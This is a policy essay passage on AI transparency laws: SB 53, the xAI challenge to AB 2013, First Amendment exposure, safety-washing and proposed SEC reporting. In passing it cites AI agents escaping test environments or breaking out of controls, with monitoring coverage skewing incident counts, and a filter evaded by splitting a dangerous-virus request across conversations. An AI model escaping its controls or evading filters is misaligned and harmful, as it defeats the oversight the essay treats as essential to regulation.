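The delay also weakens the pressure on developers. Diners avoid a restaurant with a C hygiene grade, and the owner can clean the kitchen before many people fall ill. But if the first clear sign of bad procedures at an AI developer is a catastrophe, the market will respond too late to prevent it. Stanford's critique makes a version of this argument, saying that a law like SB 53 would not have prevented the Chernobyl disaster. It also notes that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and that nutrition labels have not solved obesity.

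The critique's examples show only that disclosure did not eliminate a harm. Without it, the crash might have been worse or obesity more common. An 8% reduction in the chance of a catastrophe would be worth having, just as an 8% cut in emissions is. But it would leave 92% of the risk, which is a good reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

Researchers can partly get around the problem by counting near misses, such as agents that escaped their test environment but did little damage. Near misses happen often enough to study, but they are informative only if they have the same causes as disasters. That is plausible when a test environment is badly isolated, and less clear when terrorists misuse a model.

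### Secrets and short shelf lives

Some facts about AI safeguards could help people cause harm if published, unlike a cement works' emissions figure. Suppose a developer finds that its filter blocks 99% of requests for help with a dangerous virus but fails when the user spreads the request over several conversations. Outside experts would need to know this to judge the filter, but it would also help someone trying to get past it.

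Bommasani and colleagues list security among the limits on transparency, along with personal privacy, trade secrets, free speech and the risk of slowing innovation. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to redact, and readers can't tell whether a particular redaction hides a dangerous detail or an embarrassing one. A developer could still publish the 1% failure rate without describing the method that causes it.

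A second difference is that AI models change faster than industrial equipment. When American plants cut their emissions in 2012, managers were looking at rivals' figures for 2010, which were still useful because kilns and furnaces last for decades. A two-year-old description of an AI model's safeguards may be about a model the developer has since withdrawn. SB 53 sensibly addresses this by requiring a transparency report with each new model. But if the developer also changes its tests each time, readers can't tell whether the new model is safer than the last.

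Firger says that AI needs the tools of climate finance on a faster timeline, because new models ship in months. But he also finds that introducing climate reporting gradually over ten years helped it succeed. Developers would release many generations of models while AI rules were introduced that slowly, so legislators may have to accept worse first reports to get them sooner.

### Penalties, insiders and safety-washing

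The clearest advantage of AI disclosure over climate disclosure is legal. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, while climate disclosure laws do not require companies to meet their targets. SB 53 also protects staff who report breaches.

Even when a text is binding, someone has to check that developers follow it. The law firm Akerman notes that California and New York have no clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its framework. Illinois's audits may provide one. Stanford's critique adds that the California attorney general's office, which alone can enforce SB 53, also handles consumer, antitrust, environmental and civil rights cases. The office's suit against OpenAI shows that it will spend time on AI, but it brought that case only after a widely publicised attack and under older laws.

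Safety-washing is the AI equivalent of greenwashing. *Beware safety-washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that a company gives safety high priority, when this is not true. A developer might choose whichever approach to safety is most convenient, or publicise a safety team that has little power. According to the post, this gives the public a false sense of security and can lead people to work for a harmful company by mistake. It also removes a reason for the company to do real safety work, because it is already getting praise.

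One commenter replied that safety-washing is harder to detect than greenwashing. Outsiders can look at a company's emissions, the commenter argued, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is hard to say objectively that a developer is doing it wrong. The commenter feared that people would use the term "safety-washing" as a "bludgeon" against anyone who disagreed with them about safety. The post's author accepted the point but doubted that people understood the right approach to climate change or humane farming as well as the commenter implied.

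The commenter is right about claims that a model is safe, but claims about what a developer did are much easier to test. If a developer says it monitors all its agents, investigators can look for the logs, much as Australia's regulator checked Vanguard's screening of bonds. The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in monitoring, and people can agree on that even if they disagree about the long-term dangers of AI.

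### Could the climate ruling reach SB 53?

In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to disclose facts about their own emissions, but not predictions or value judgments about climate risk. SB 53 requires developers to disclose both facts and judgments, so a challenger could use the ruling against the part that requires judgments.

The challenger would start with the risk assessments. To write one, a developer must predict events that have never happened and decide which precautions they justify. Experts and politicians disagree about both. California also chose the topics that the framework must cover. The Ninth Circuit objected to similar features in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, where social media companies had to "recast" their practices "in language prescribed by the State" (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's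 Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, 2024).

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes an even closer precedent. Another California law required online services to report the risks their products posed to children and how they would reduce those risks. The Ninth Circuit blocked that requirement because it made businesses "opine on" the risk of harmful content. SB 53's framework requirement has much the same structure but covers catastrophic risks instead of harm to children.

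A challenger could also argue that SB 53 has little to do with commercial transactions because it exists to protect bystanders rather than buyers. If a court agreed and applied strict scrutiny, it might point to direct regulation as the less restrictive method, as in the climate case.

California has good answers. A framework describes the developer's own products and procedures, while Scope 3 figures concern other companies. In *X Corp.*, the judges suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies, and much of a framework does only that. Anthropic has warned prospective investors about catastrophic incidents, which makes it harder to argue that the subject is irrelevant to them. The state's interest in preventing mass deaths is about as strong as an interest can be.

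Scientific disagreement alone may not defeat the law. Sokhansanj and Arnold contrast the Ninth Circuit's rejection of cancer warnings for glyphosate with its 2019 decision upholding a notice about radiation from mobile phones. Scientists disagreed about that danger too, but the notice did not make shops take sides in a heated political dispute. Opinions can differ on whether AI catastrophes are more like radiation or hate speech, and the recent fights over state AI laws make the comparison with hate speech easier to argue.

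A lack of evidence could be California's weak point, even under intermediate scrutiny. In *Sanchez*, the state was able to cite studies in which companies cut their emissions after being required to report them. It has no comparable evidence for safety frameworks and, for the reasons above, may never have any. It would probably have to rely more on its interest in informing investors and the public.

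Applied to the parts of SB 53, the court's distinction might sort them as follows:

| Part of SB 53 | Closest comparison in the earlier cases | Likely exposure to a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Test results for a released model | Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Low: facts about the developer's own product |
| Reports of past incidents | Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Low: facts, unless the developer must judge how far the risk has risen |
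| Description of procedures already in use | Existing content-moderation policies | Moderate: mostly facts, but under headings the state chose |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk | Climate-risk reports and reports on risks to children | High: predictions and judgments on a disputed subject |

The parts of SB 53 most open to a legal challenge are also the hardest for outsiders to verify. If a court blocked only the requirement to publish risk assessments, the law would still require much of the information that outsiders can check. But developers must base their safeguards on those assessments, so without them the public would have more trouble judging whether the safeguards were adequate.

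### xAI's lawsuit over training data

The first test of an AI disclosure law in the Ninth Circuit concerns a different statute, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, such as where the data came from and whether they include personal information. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued over the law in December 2025.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his reasoning that the required summaries are commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use xAI's model or another one. xAI had argued that California wanted to influence what the company's models say by exposing biased data. Bernal replied that this language came from a supporter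 of the bill, not the statute. He applied intermediate scrutiny but thought it too early to decide whether the law required more than necessary, and he warned that xAI might still win on a fuller record.

If xAI wins its appeal on broad grounds, the ruling could undermine SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Campaigners quoted in the article thought such a ruling was unlikely but would be very damaging. xAI's other arguments, that the law it is challenging destroys its trade secrets and is too vague, pose less of a threat to other statutes. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, filed a brief that compares the summaries to an ingredient label and asks the court to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test.

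The judges heard the appeal on 18 November, nine days after the climate ruling. They seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, Law360, 2026). A win for California would give SB 53 only limited support, because AB 2013 concerns what went into a training set, which is a fact about the past. The judges could uphold that law without deciding whether a state may require a forecast of catastrophic risk.

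### Proposals for better disclosure

Strauss and colleagues want listed companies to describe how they govern and test AI in a standing section of their annual reports to the SEC. To bring in private developers, they would count every investor behind a pooled fund and require a company to report once it has raised a set amount privately, perhaps $1 billion over its lifetime. This route might be safer in court. The judge who first heard the climate case said that securities filings belong to a "broader regulatory apparatus" that California's laws lacked, according to Mondaq's *District Court Rejects First Amendment Challenge To California Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The main objection is that securities law protects investors, so it would capture a system failure that drives away a developer's customers but could miss a danger that falls almost entirely on third parties.

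**Counting incidents and tests.** The same paper proposes a dedicated item on Form 8-K for AI incidents, modelled on the SEC's 2023 rule for cyberattacks. Companies would have to report within four business days. They would also track figures such as how often a model produces harmful output, to help them decide when an incident is material. The paper says cyberattack reports have become faster and more comparable and that companies seem to be devoting more resources to cybersecurity, though it offers no comparison group. SB 53, by contrast, dropped testing disclosure requirements that SB 1047 had contained, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes.

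Incident counts can make the companies that monitor most closely look less safe. Suppose agents at two developers each break out of their controls 50 times in a year. One developer monitors 90% of its agents' activity and finds 45 cases, while the other monitors 10% and finds 5. The second looks nine times safer. Publishing the share of activity monitored would correct much of this distortion, if somebody checks that figure too. Counts of tests have a similar flaw, because a developer can run a thousand easy ones.

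Firger wants investors to promote "good enough" definitions of responsible AI now, without waiting for an AI version of the TCFD. Strauss and colleagues propose that the SEC define a material AI incident in plain English and attach standard machine-readable tags to companies' answers so analysts can compare them. Shared definitions would have helped in the dispute over OpenAI's framework.

A fixed definition can become outdated, and companies will try to influence whoever writes it. Another commenter on the safety-washing post points to the Fair Trade movement, where the involvement of large companies seems to have weakened existing standards and led to more weak certification schemes. The law also limits such definitions. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts and not to make companies adopt the government's view of a disputed question. A state could probably define "an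 agent that gained access to an outside network without permission". Its legal position would be weaker if it defined "an unacceptable risk to humanity" and required developers to report against that definition.

**There should be a public record of changes.** Strauss and colleagues propose that companies consider reporting immediately when they change a model's safeguards in a way likely to affect harmful output. Standard tags would let readers follow these changes over time, much as Harvard's tool does for climate targets. SB 53 already requires developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks, which would provide some of the information. But companies may stop making commitments they could later retreat from, because the record would permanently show each retreat. Requiring frameworks to state certain numbers, such as the minimum days of outside testing, would make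 such commitments harder to avoid.

Stanford's critique gives SB 53 an average score of 1.75 out of 5 on four principles of AI oversight, though the scores are one author's judgment. It argues that better disclosure may not be enough and that the state should pair it with performance standards and stronger enforcement. The vetoed SB 1047 took a similar approach, with penalties of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The main objection is that a standard for the whole problem would require agreement on what counts as safe, which the field still lacks. Regulators could begin with narrower, less disputed rules, such as a requirement to confirm that an isolated test environment is actually isolated.
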